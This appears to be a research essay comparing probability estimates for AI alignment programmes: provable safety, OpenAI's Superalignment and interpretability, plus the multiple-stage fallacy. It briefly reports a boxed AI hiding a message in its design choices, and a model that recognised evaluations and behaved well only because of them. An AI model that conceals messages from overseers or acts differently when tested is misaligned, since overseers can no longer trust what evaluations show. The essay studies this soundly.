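Several advocates of provable safety have claimed that nothing else can work. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro titled their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, argued that their approach was necessary and the main alternatives inadequate. Bengio later became scientific director of Safeguarded AI. A related proposal, *Gaia Network*, states that only plans built on negotiation and model-based decisions "stand a chance of feasibility".

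None of these claims implies that provable safety will probably work. If it has a 2% chance of success and every other approach has none, it is the only approach that could work, but it will still almost certainly fail. An argument against the alternatives doesn't raise that chance, though it may persuade a funder to support the research, because there would be nothing better to fund.

A co-author of the 2023 explanation made both judgements in a later review. He still considered Dalrymple's the "only plan" that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the period of acute risk, and thought it could do so fairly democratically. But he wrote that it was "probably not going to happen in time". Nate Soares of MIRI also separated the two questions. He doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but gave him credit for a plan that was "maybe feasible" if they did.

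### A correct proof about the wrong world

The most basic objection is that a certificate covers only what is in the model. In the drone example, if gusts come in 30% of seconds instead of the modeled 20%, the chance of reaching the boundary is (0.3/0.7)¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,800. That is more than 200 times the certified limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. At 40%, the chance is about 1 in 58.

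Infra-Bayesianism offers a partial answer, because the modellers could write that the chance of a gust lies between 20% and 30% and require a proof for the worst case. The drone would then have to start 14 metres from the boundary to meet the specification, whereas 9 metres would be enough if the chance were known to be 20%. A wider range makes the guarantee more robust but rules out more of the things people might want the drone to do.

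Modeling a range of gusts doesn't protect the drone from hacking if the model omits hackers. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the framework doesn't solve the problem of facts that nobody has thought to consider. Dalrymple's thesis adds a monitor that compares incoming data with the model to detect anomalies. The monitor would soon detect unexpectedly frequent gusts, but it might detect a hacker only after the drone had changed course.

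Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, put the objection to Dalrymple in another form, worrying that the scheme only moves his uncertainty from the AI to the world model. Dalrymple replied that the two differ greatly in complexity. The best engineering designs, such as computer chips, have billions of parts, but the best scientific theories are short. An AI could therefore produce a design and a proof that no human can follow, while people checked only the scientific assumptions they rest on. He thinks those assumptions are already known for anything on the scale of human infrastructure.

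He added that the model would only have to support proofs, for example that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. It isn't a simulator and wouldn't have to predict the weather 15 years ahead. Auditing it might still take many thousands of scientists, or even hundreds of thousands, with help from AI.

This reply is more convincing for power grids than for a system that interacts with the whole of society. Physics may be simple enough, but no comparably short and reliable theory describes how people respond to a powerful AI. Kolly and Segerie said it was unclear how much of human civilisation the model would have to include.

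### Missing prototypes

A commenter under their post doubted that the world model could be accurate enough with a feasible amount of computing, that anyone could prove the relevant properties, and that the world would accept the expense even if both worked. They proposed a robot factory as a test. They thought AI would have to be able to run something like that to be useful, but found it quite implausible that anyone could build one and prove it safe with this method. They wanted Dalrymple to try minimal prototypes of the hardest parts first and wrote, "I expect this to fail".

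The later review gives this objection some support. The reviewer judged the programme roughly on track politically, since Dalrymple had won funding and prominent allies, but not technically. The 2023 roadmap had included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy video game for trying out the mathematics, but two years later nobody seemed to have built it. The reviewer called the lack of prototypes his "number one concern". He argued that if a prototype was simple to build, it should already exist, and if it was difficult, the plan was harder than advertised. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, had no idea what such a game could be. Someone later pointed out that ARIA had issued a funding call for a video-game test of the scheme.

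Kolly and Segerie also identified a timing problem. They thought that writing the world model would require a more capable AI than publishing papers at a leading machine learning conference, and they regarded the ability to publish such papers as the threshold for self-improving AI. The tools for the safe method would then arrive only after the dangerous period had begun. Large AI companies would have to stop building bigger models for at least a year while others finished the work.

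### What narrow successes would show

Proponents can accept much of this and still expect useful results. In 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, proposed starting with small applications such as allocating funds and managing power grids. Formal methods have already had some successes of this kind. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Proofs have historically become much harder as systems grow, but she expects AI to change that.

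ARIA's current projects are similarly limited. Dalrymple's suggested demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

Dalrymple also thinks a superintelligence locked in a secure container could safely solve problems that have exactly one correct answer. If people asked it to design a mask, many designs might meet the requirements, and the AI could hide a message in its choice among them. People would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until the AI could prove that only one design was best. He estimates that such tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP, which is the share of the economy the method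 could cover in principle, not its chance of success.

Successes like these would be weak evidence for the full scheme because ARIA chose problems on which the method ought to do well. The 2024 thesis called for early applications that scientists already understood and could in principle predict, with existing solutions to compare against. Those criteria exclude most of what critics consider hard. A failure would be more informative, since a method that can't produce a useful guarantee for a supply chain is very unlikely to produce one for a superintelligence acting in the world.

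Ammann defines success for the programme itself as credible demonstrations on important systems, and the tools that made them possible, by the end of 2027. That is a much easier target than the one Dalrymple set in 2022. We found no stated probability of success for either target.

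## Ambitious interpretability and OpenAI's Superalignment: goals with dates

Like Dalrymple, OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates without odds. In 2023 OpenAI set out to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, by mid-2027. Anthropic hopes to be able to detect most problems inside its models by 2027. The only percentage we found from a leader of either effort is 85%, from OpenAI's Jan Leike, who gave no deadline for it.

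### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the team's goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The company said it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". In a footnote, it required a solution to include evidence that would convince other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

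The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to do the hardest part, working out how to align something smarter. Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people had to do only 1% of the work, the same staff could produce up to 100 times as much research.

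Filan wondered whether this was circular. An AI that can do alignment research has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, so it might already be dangerous. He asked what would be left for that system to solve if the team could align it. Leike answered that people could give it small, well-defined tasks and combine the results, so that it never needed long-term goals of its own. Aligning superintelligence would be a further problem, and he didn't think anyone knew what a solution would look like.

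He planned to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year to work on aligning superintelligence. If AI progress was too slow to provide a capable enough model, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

### What the 85% referred to

Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the plan a 15% chance of success. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which "could be a much harder question". He gave "some version of the plan that we currently have" an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. In another interview that summer, he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was "pretty likely going to work".

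The 85% and the 15% are compatible. Suppose someone is 85% sure that the plan will work eventually. If it does, their median is 8 years, with the same spread as in the table for Wentworth's plan, where one standard deviation halves or doubles the time. The chance of finishing within four years is then 15.9% if the plan works, and overall it is:

0.85 × 0.159 ≈ 0.135

Leike's estimate rose mainly because language models had turned out easier to align than he had feared. They start out knowing a lot about what people want, and people can talk to them. Training on human ratings had also worked much better than he expected. On the kinds of task that OpenAI's customers paid for, human evaluators preferred a model trained this way to one 100 times its size without this training. He added that researchers could now measure their progress, and that judging research is easier than producing it, just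 as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one.

These are mostly reasons to think that people can align an AI about as capable as themselves. Leike said he didn't expect the methods he could measure and improve to be enough for superintelligence. His 85% therefore also depends on the automated researcher solving a problem that nobody could yet describe in detail, and he gave no separate odds for that step.

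### The pledge and the closure

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike told Wiblin that the secured total included everything the company had on order, and that the 20% share was far more than it had ever devoted to alignment.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

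For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In OpenAI's defence, it had pledged the computing power to the problem and not only to this team, as Leike had stressed to Wiblin. But Leike's complaint after he resigned suggests he didn't think the company had kept to the spirit of the promise.

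The 85% figure has no deadline and doesn't require OpenAI to be the one that succeeds, so the closure doesn't test it. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI never made "a focused, concerted effort", so the closure doesn't test the company's optimism about such an effort either. The team did publish some research, including December 2023 experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

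Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that if the team used up its 20% and had a good plan for more, it could make a strong case for getting it. But the team couldn't get even the original 20%. Leike's reasons for the 85% didn't address whether a company would keep supplying staff and chips, so taking that figure as the odds for this team leaves out the risk that ended the project.

Forecasting sites have treated the team's dissolution differently. On the play-money site Manifold, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* resolved to "no" in May 2024, three years before the deadline, because dissolution meant failure under the question's rules. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, which has a deadline of 30 June 2027, remained open because the company could still make the announcement without the team. In June 2026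 its 218 forecasters put the chance at 1%.

Leike moved to Anthropic and is still pursuing a similar plan. By April 2026 he had written in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning superintelligence was "an unsolved problem", but that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. He gave no new percentage. He thought the automated researcher was "in sight", which would put it not far behind his 2023 schedule, but he reported little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, which include much of alignment research.

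A commenter replied that Leike had overlooked another problem. Human science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different ones. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle errors, with no independent researchers to catch them.

### What full reverse-engineering would deliver

The Superalignment team meant to use interpretability as one check among several. The most ambitious form of interpretability would recover the whole algorithm a network has learned, so that people could read it somewhat as a programmer reads code. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a small piece of such an algorithm. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal representation of "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". If researchers had traced every such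 path, they could look for a tendency to lie or seek power without waiting for the model to act on it. They might also be able to identify the model's dangerous knowledge and block every trick for extracting it, instead of discovering the tricks one at a time.

Researchers are still far from this. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, it had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. It had also traced only a small number of the paths between concepts, and he expects there to be millions.

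### Amodei's two dates

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei states Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He doesn't give a percentage for either.

His target and his bet concern slightly different events, since a tool could find most problems in the models of 2027 and still fail on more advanced ones. Even so, the date he is willing to bet on is at least three years later than his target. He says the work is urgent because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If it does, reliable interpretability will come too late by his forecast, and he argues for export controls on chips partly because they might allow another year or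 two.

As of October 2026, we found no announcement that Anthropic had reached the goal. The company has under three months left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or almost fifteen if it means the end. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that Anthropic was still far from the goal. Leike wrote that the best overall measure of a model's alignment was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the result, but he called this measure "very imperfect". The audits rely mainly on the model's behaviour, and Anthropic used methods that examine the model's internals to check whether the audits were misleading.

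Those methods have proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Researchers found that the model was often recognising the tests and behaving well because of them. When they weakened its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Interpretability helped to expose this problem, but the researchers already had a suspicious result to investigate. Meeting the goal to "reliably detect most model problems" would also require finding problems that nobody suspects.

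It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. One option is to plant flaws, as in an experiment Amodei describes in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded used interpretability. Repeating this many times would give a success rate for planted flaws, though flaws that arise naturally might be harder to find.

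### Nanda's retreat and Gao's defence

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, helped found the field and once hoped to understand models fully. In 2025 Wiblin summarised Nanda's new view as that the most ambitious version of interpretability was "probably dead". Nanda is quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He didn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understood enough to give robust guarantees. He doesn't appear to have given a numerical probability of success.

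At the end of that year, his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic used to find its 30 million concepts. The team had predicted that a detector built from such concepts would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. It now picks tasks where it can tell within a reasonable time whether a method helps, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that a simple method had worked better than complicated ones in the Sonnet case.

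The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", but that it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. Its main argument for the change was that the new approach looked more useful. A team could believe that and still think the ambitious goal had a fair chance of success, so the decision doesn't show what odds the team would give.

One commenter worried that researchers in AI safety were giving up on fundamental science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, so anyone who insists on a clear path to impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

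Leo Gao answered the pessimists a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability were "greatly exaggerated". He cites progress in isolating the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with explanations that are becoming simpler and more faithful to what the network computes. This progress is on small pieces of networks, and he gives no probability that it will extend to a whole one. Christiano, who is also pursuing an ambitious version, thinks ARC's approach is more likely to work than the others.

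*On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closer to a forecast with a deadline. It is "confident" that researchers can build the necessary tools, and says the real question is whether they can do so before developers widely deploy superintelligent models. Its answer is "I believe we can", again without a number.

### What a target date says about the odds

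People may choose a target for reasons unrelated to how likely they are to meet it. Leike said his team picked four years because it wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed quickly. The last reason concerns when the world might need a solution. On achievability, he told Wiblin only that it was a deadline "we still think we could actually meet", which someone could truthfully say whether they put the chance at 15% or 60%. When Wiblin suggested that it was the most ambitious target that wouldn't make Leike laugh, Leike replied that a lot can be done in four years.

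The forecaster in the earlier calculation could, with the same beliefs, announce a four-year target with a 13.5% chance of success or a 16-year target with a 71.5% chance. So a reader can infer from a target only that the speaker thinks success by that date is possible, and perhaps when they think it will be needed. Learning more requires a separate statement, such as Amodei's bet on 2030 to 2035.

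For the same reason, a missed target may reveal little about the plan. If the forecaster's four years pass without success, their confidence that the plan will eventually work should fall only slightly:

(0.85 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.135) ≈ 0.83

Missing the 16-year target would lower the probability to about 47%. In 2023 Leike promised that his team would tell the public if it missed its goal. The team no longer exists, and if July 2027 passes without a solution, that will be only weak evidence against his 85% estimate.

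## How the figures compare and how they were reasoned

The estimates in the five cases differ in size and in what they refer to. A dash in the table means we found no stated deadline or condition.

| Who and when | Success event | Deadline | Conditions | Figure or wording | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2014 | Someone programs sufficient safeguards into advanced AI | – | – | 5% | Not known |
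| Christiano, 2021 | Someone can develop an alignment algorithm that looks right on paper | – | – | "like 50-50" | Overall judgement |
| Wentworth, 2021 | His plan or another path works | Before AGI | The field forms a paradigm | "better than a 50/50 chance" | Rate of progress, plus time for delays |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Humanity survives | – | – | "from 0% to 0%", not meant literally | Many things must go right at the first attempt |
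| Dalrymple, 2022 | Someone develops his method for provable safety | 5 to 10 years | The plan's hypotheses are true | Hypotheses "quite plausible"; no probability found | Judgement of each hypothesis |
| Christiano, 2023 | Explanations work for every intended application | – | – | 10–20% | Overall judgement |
| Leike, 2023 | Some version of OpenAI's plan aligns superintelligence | – | – | 85% | Encouraging results with language models |
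| OpenAI, 2023 | The core technical problems are solved | Four years | A "focused, concerted effort" | "optimistic" | Not known |
| MIRI, January 2024 | The alignment field prevents extinction | In time to do so | – | "very unlikely" | Judgement of the field's pace |
| Wentworth, 2024 | A good outcome from any source | – | – | "definitely below 50%" | Lowered his estimate after setbacks |
| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability reliably diagnoses very advanced AI | 5 to 10 years | – | would "bet strongly" | Overall judgement |
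| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | Before superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete | – | About 10% | Two named bets, with an analogy to mathematics |

### Which figures are comparable

Christiano's estimates from 2023 and 2026 are the easiest to compare, because both concern ARC's search for explanations. His figures are harder to compare with Wentworth's. Both men count only success that comes in time, but Wentworth included "entirely different paths" in his odds, while Christiano counts only ARC's own goals. Wentworth was also writing five years earlier, when more time remained. Some of the gap between their figures therefore comes from estimating different events.

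Neither Leike's 85% nor Christiano's 50-50 has a deadline, but they are probabilities of different events. Leike's is for aligning superintelligence, and Christiano's is for finding an algorithm that looks right on paper. Such an algorithm could fail in practice, and a method that never looked right on paper could work for reasons nobody foresaw, so one person could hold both estimates.

People who give similar figures can also disagree. Soares gave a 5% chance that anyone at all would build sufficient safeguards, while Christiano gives a 10% chance that a single organisation, ARC, will succeed. Someone could hold both views only if they expected that ARC's success would often not make AI safe, perhaps because developers ignored its work.

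The statements about survival can't be compared with the rest without an estimate of how much survival depends on alignment research. Similar timelines also don't imply similar odds of success. Dalrymple and Amodei both named 5 to 10 years, but Amodei said he would bet on his timeline, while Dalrymple was estimating how long the work would take.

### Multiplying the steps

None of these people published a probability for every step and multiplied them, but ARC has described a pipeline that makes a good example. It has roughly six steps:

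1. Detect structure as training adds it to a model.
2. Convert that structure into advice.
3. Use the advice to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour.
4. Describe the inputs the model will meet.
5. Estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour on those inputs.
6. Train the model to lower the estimate.

Small changes in optimism about each step greatly change the overall estimate. If each of the six steps has a 60% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all six work is about 5%. At 70% per step it is 12%, and at 80% it is 26%. Few people could defend 70% over 60% or 80% for the second step, since ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of it.

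Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against this kind of calculation altogether. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages, listed in the reference page *Multiple stage fallacy*, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

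The main mistake, according to Yudkowsky, is to judge a late step as if the earlier ones had told us nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that neural networks are the kind of thing ARC can explain. If they are, each of the six steps has a 90% chance of working, and if they aren't, each has a 50% chance. Every step then looks 70% likely at the outset, and multiplying gives 12%. But the correct figure is:

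0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.27

Someone who has watched five steps succeed should give the sixth about 88%, because five successes are good evidence that networks can be explained. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) makes the same point about Trump's sixth stage. Van Gelder adds that this may help explain why people seem so bad at multiplying the probabilities of independent events. One possible reason is that the chains of events people meet in ordinary life are seldom independent.

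Making each step's probability properly conditional on the earlier steps is hard, even for someone who knows to do it. Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replied that he had made every step conditional on the ones before. For instance, he had thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post was not fully convinced, noting that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry, and that would improve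 the odds of nearly every later step. With around 30 steps, nobody can work through all such connections.

Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid extreme probabilities. The market price of 74% implied something like a 90% chance for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which he says would have sounded overconfident without the market. This caution compounds over many steps. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, the plan has a 74% chance of working, but someone who never gives a step more than 90% would estimate about 35%. Someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more steps.

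These are reasons to multiply carefully, but I don't think they justify Yudkowsky's advice never to do it. Kaufman argues that listing the steps guards against the planning fallacy, and that businesses estimate fairly well how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled the top forecasters using the method all the time. Another commenter objected that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss a calculation without finding the mistake in it.

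Yudkowsky's own pessimism also rests on the claim that many things must go right. Developers of image generators had to solve many problems too, and they succeeded. He could reply that they did it by trial and error, since a bad picture does little harm. Counting problems doesn't settle whether alignment researchers will also be able to work by trial and error, which is the real disagreement.

Leaving steps out is the opposite error, and the five cases contain clearer examples of it. Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives 26%, but someone who forgets two of them gets 41%. Leike's reasons for his 85% didn't cover his company's support, and Dalrymple later lost hope in the international agreement that his plan needed. In both cases the problem arose outside the research, where a researcher's list of steps is likely to be least complete.

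### Adding up separate routes

A chain of steps also gives too low an answer if there is more than one way to succeed. If three independent routes each have a 4% chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115

If three routes each have a 4% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11.5%, slightly below the 12% from adding them. The chance is lower if the routes depend on the same thing, though in the table each route still has a 4% chance on its own.

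| What the three routes have in common | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5% |
| A requirement with a 40% chance; each route then has a 10% chance | 10.8% |
| A requirement with an 8% chance; each route then has a 50% chance | 7.0% |
| They succeed or fail together | 4.0% |

A shared requirement does little to reduce the benefit of having several routes if it will probably be met or if the routes remain difficult afterwards. It matters most when it is the main obstacle, as understanding abstraction is for Wentworth. In *The Plan* he described a second route besides measuring abstractions, using what he calls selection theorems. These would show which structures training or evolution tends to produce, such as a division into modules, and so give researchers new tools for studying agents. But if the chance of understanding abstraction in time is 60%, extra routes like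 this can't raise his total chance of success much above 60%.

Christiano's odds for ordinary methods also depend on whether their failures are connected. If ten methods each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all ten would fail about 0.1% of the time. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance that existing methods break down at 20–30%, and he stresses that their failures are correlated. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Then every attempt to shape their behaviour through training would fail at once.

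Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers an example with four safeguards against extinction: a technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the AI turns out to have safe goals, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But the best way to oversee a powerful AI may be to use another AI, which won't help if nobody can align one. Grossi therefore gives oversight only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, which raises the chance of total failure to about 9.4%. The 50% figures are only placeholders for unknown values, so the size of the change matters more than the result.

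Routes that nobody has thought of are even harder to estimate, because there is nothing to calibrate the estimate against. Grossi shows that adding one catch-all safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the risk to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contained four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be about 0.4%. Wentworth's "entirely different paths" are a catch-all of this kind, and he didn't say how much of his better-than-even chance came from them.

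Adding routes to success can inflate an estimate, just as multiplying steps can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that small overestimates accumulate across many routes. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a combined chance of 18%. If each is rated at 5% instead, the combined chance is 40%, although hardly anyone can tell a 2% idea from a 5% one. The post notes that people rarely do this calculation explicitly and more often call the case for something "disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit.

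### Extrapolating progress in theory

Wentworth based his estimate of five years for a paradigm on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a feeling for how close the ideas were. Such an estimate requires knowing how much work is left as well as how fast it is going. Progress in Dalrymple's field can be measured in at least one way, by the size of the networks that software can verify. Theoretical work has no similar measure, and solving one problem often reveals another.

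Suppose a theory has ten known problems and its authors solve two a year, so they expect to finish in five years. If each year's work also uncovers one new problem, they will need ten years, and if it uncovers two, they will never finish. In all three cases they could honestly report steady progress, because they solve problems at the same rate.

Something like this seems to have happened to Wentworth. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* he wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its handling of approximation, so it was time to turn to practice. He had solved a real problem, but others remained, and by *The Plan − 2025 Update* he was looking for the next theoretical foothold.

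Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Wentworth expects the gap between theory and practice to be very hard to cross only the first few times. He compares this to transistors, where engineers could invent other designs without much new theory once one worked. If he's right, progress will look slow in the early years and be much faster later. But a researcher in those years can't tell from the pace alone whether the breakthrough is close.

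### The analogy with mathematics

Christiano supports his first bet, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, with the record of mathematics and physics. He says most working mathematicians and physicists believe some form of this, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle". Physicists have no name for it, but Christiano says they assign graduate students to an unexplained result until it makes sense.

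However, explained cases are easier to remember. Suppose people have explained only 60% of the surprising patterns they found, and textbooks include 90% of the explained ones but only 20% of the others. Then 87% of the patterns in textbooks have explanations, and a well-read mathematician could believe that nearly everything gets explained. A few unsolved problems are famous for being unsolved, which creates some bias in the other direction, but an obscure pattern that nobody could explain may never have been published.

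The word "eventually" also makes the claim hard to refute, because an unexplained pattern counts as an open problem rather than a counterexample, however long it stays open. A fairer test would list patterns in advance, such as every surprising numerical pattern reported in one journal in one year, and count how many had been explained ten years later. ARC's AlgZoo networks are a small list of this kind, and ARC can't yet fully explain them.

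The analogy gives less support to the second bet, that explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves. Christiano argues that mathematicians both found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. But those mathematicians could choose what to work on, and presumably preferred questions that looked answerable. Gradient descent adjusts a network to lower its error, whether or not the result is easy to explain. Christiano's "less than 50-50" for this bet seems reasonably low, though the history of mathematics isn't enough to determine whether it should be 40% or 10%.

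### Choosing the comparison class

Most of the other figures are overall judgements. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* says that a single probability about AI timelines combines things the forecaster has a model of with things they don't, and the same is true of these figures. An outside view could correct for the things the forecaster has no model of, but only if there is a suitable set of past projects.

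Kahneman's textbook team was lucky to have an expert who knew of many other teams that had tried to write a curriculum. The nearest equivalents for ARC or Wentworth are earlier alignment agendas, none of which has produced a complete solution. That record is partly a result of selection, because far fewer people would be starting new agendas if one had succeeded.

A standard way to handle a record with no successes is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely:

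estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

The rule gives 14% with no successes in 5 attempts, 4.5% with none in 20, and 1.9% with none in 50. The result depends mostly on how many agendas one counts as separate attempts, which is subjective. The rule also treats unfinished programmes as failures. Broader classes, such as all attempts to found a new science, would include some successes, but those attempts are less similar to alignment and had no deadline set by AI.

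Proponents can also argue that an unfavorable reference class doesn't apply to them. In *The Plan*, Wentworth explains that he expects faster progress on the theory of agents than MIRI had made because MIRI had asked "not-quite-the-right-questions". For example, to study agents that copy themselves, MIRI asked what one proof system could prove about its successor. Wentworth would have treated the copying as a simple model of evolution and checked it against biology.

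He may be right that MIRI asked the wrong questions, but most people who start a new programme think this about earlier ones, including the many whose own programmes then fail. To justify leaving MIRI out of the comparison, he would need evidence that his questions lead to faster results. The algorithms he hoped to have ready in early 2022 would have been good initial evidence.

### Is 10% different from 3% or 20%?

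In the table, 10% appears only twice, once on its own and once at the bottom of a range, both times from Christiano. Elsewhere, Matolcsi remembered ARC colleagues giving 10–20%, and Wentworth gave a rough 10% to alignment by default, which isn't his plan. Estimates from colleagues who discuss their odds with one another aren't independent. *Views on when AGI comes* gives this as a reason for reluctance to state probabilities at all, since stating them can contribute to information cascades, in which people adopt each other's views.

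Rounding is easier to see, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of five. For someone who rounds this way, 5% is the only option between 10% and zero, so "10%" may be the natural way to say that a project is a long shot but worth doing. People who think it isn't worth doing may round down instead, as Matolcsi did when he gave ARC about 0%.

Verbal estimates are even less precise than numerical ones. In its 2024 update, MIRI called success "very unlikely" for both alignment research and policy work, though it thought policy had the better chance. Readers can't tell how far apart the two probabilities were.

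To give a more precise figure, a proponent would need to judge the individual steps precisely. If a plan has six equally likely steps, an overall chance of 3% means each step has about a 56% chance, compared with 68% for an overall chance of 10% and 76% for 20%. A proponent who can't tell whether a typical step is nearer 68% or 76% has no basis for choosing 10% over 20%. Choosing between 3% and 10% is only a little easier, since it requires telling 56% from 68%.

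Practice with scored forecasts would help less than one might hope. If events happen one time in ten, forecasting 3% instead of 10% worsens the average score on the simpler Brier scale only from 0.090 to 0.095, and forecasting 20% worsens it to 0.100. With differences this small, a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of two or three for years without noticing. Christiano's 2023 range of 10–20% probably described the precision of his judgement better than a single figure would have.

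## How accurate people are about their own projects

People's forecasts about their own work are usually too optimistic when checked against the results. The size of the error varies greatly, and one study suggests it may be small among people who expect to fail. That is relevant to an estimate like Christiano's 10%, since he expects ARC to miss its most ambitious goals.

### Authors and their papers

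NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning, the field to which many alignment researchers belong. Its 2021 meeting received 9,034 papers. A few days after the submission deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors how likely each of their papers was to be accepted, and reminded them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). The median of the 9,907 predictions was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of the papers.

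About half of the predictions were 75% or higher, and more than one in twenty were 100%. Such confidence is hard to justify even for a good paper, because reviewers disagree so much. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* describes an experiment at the same meeting in which two independent committees judged some of the papers.

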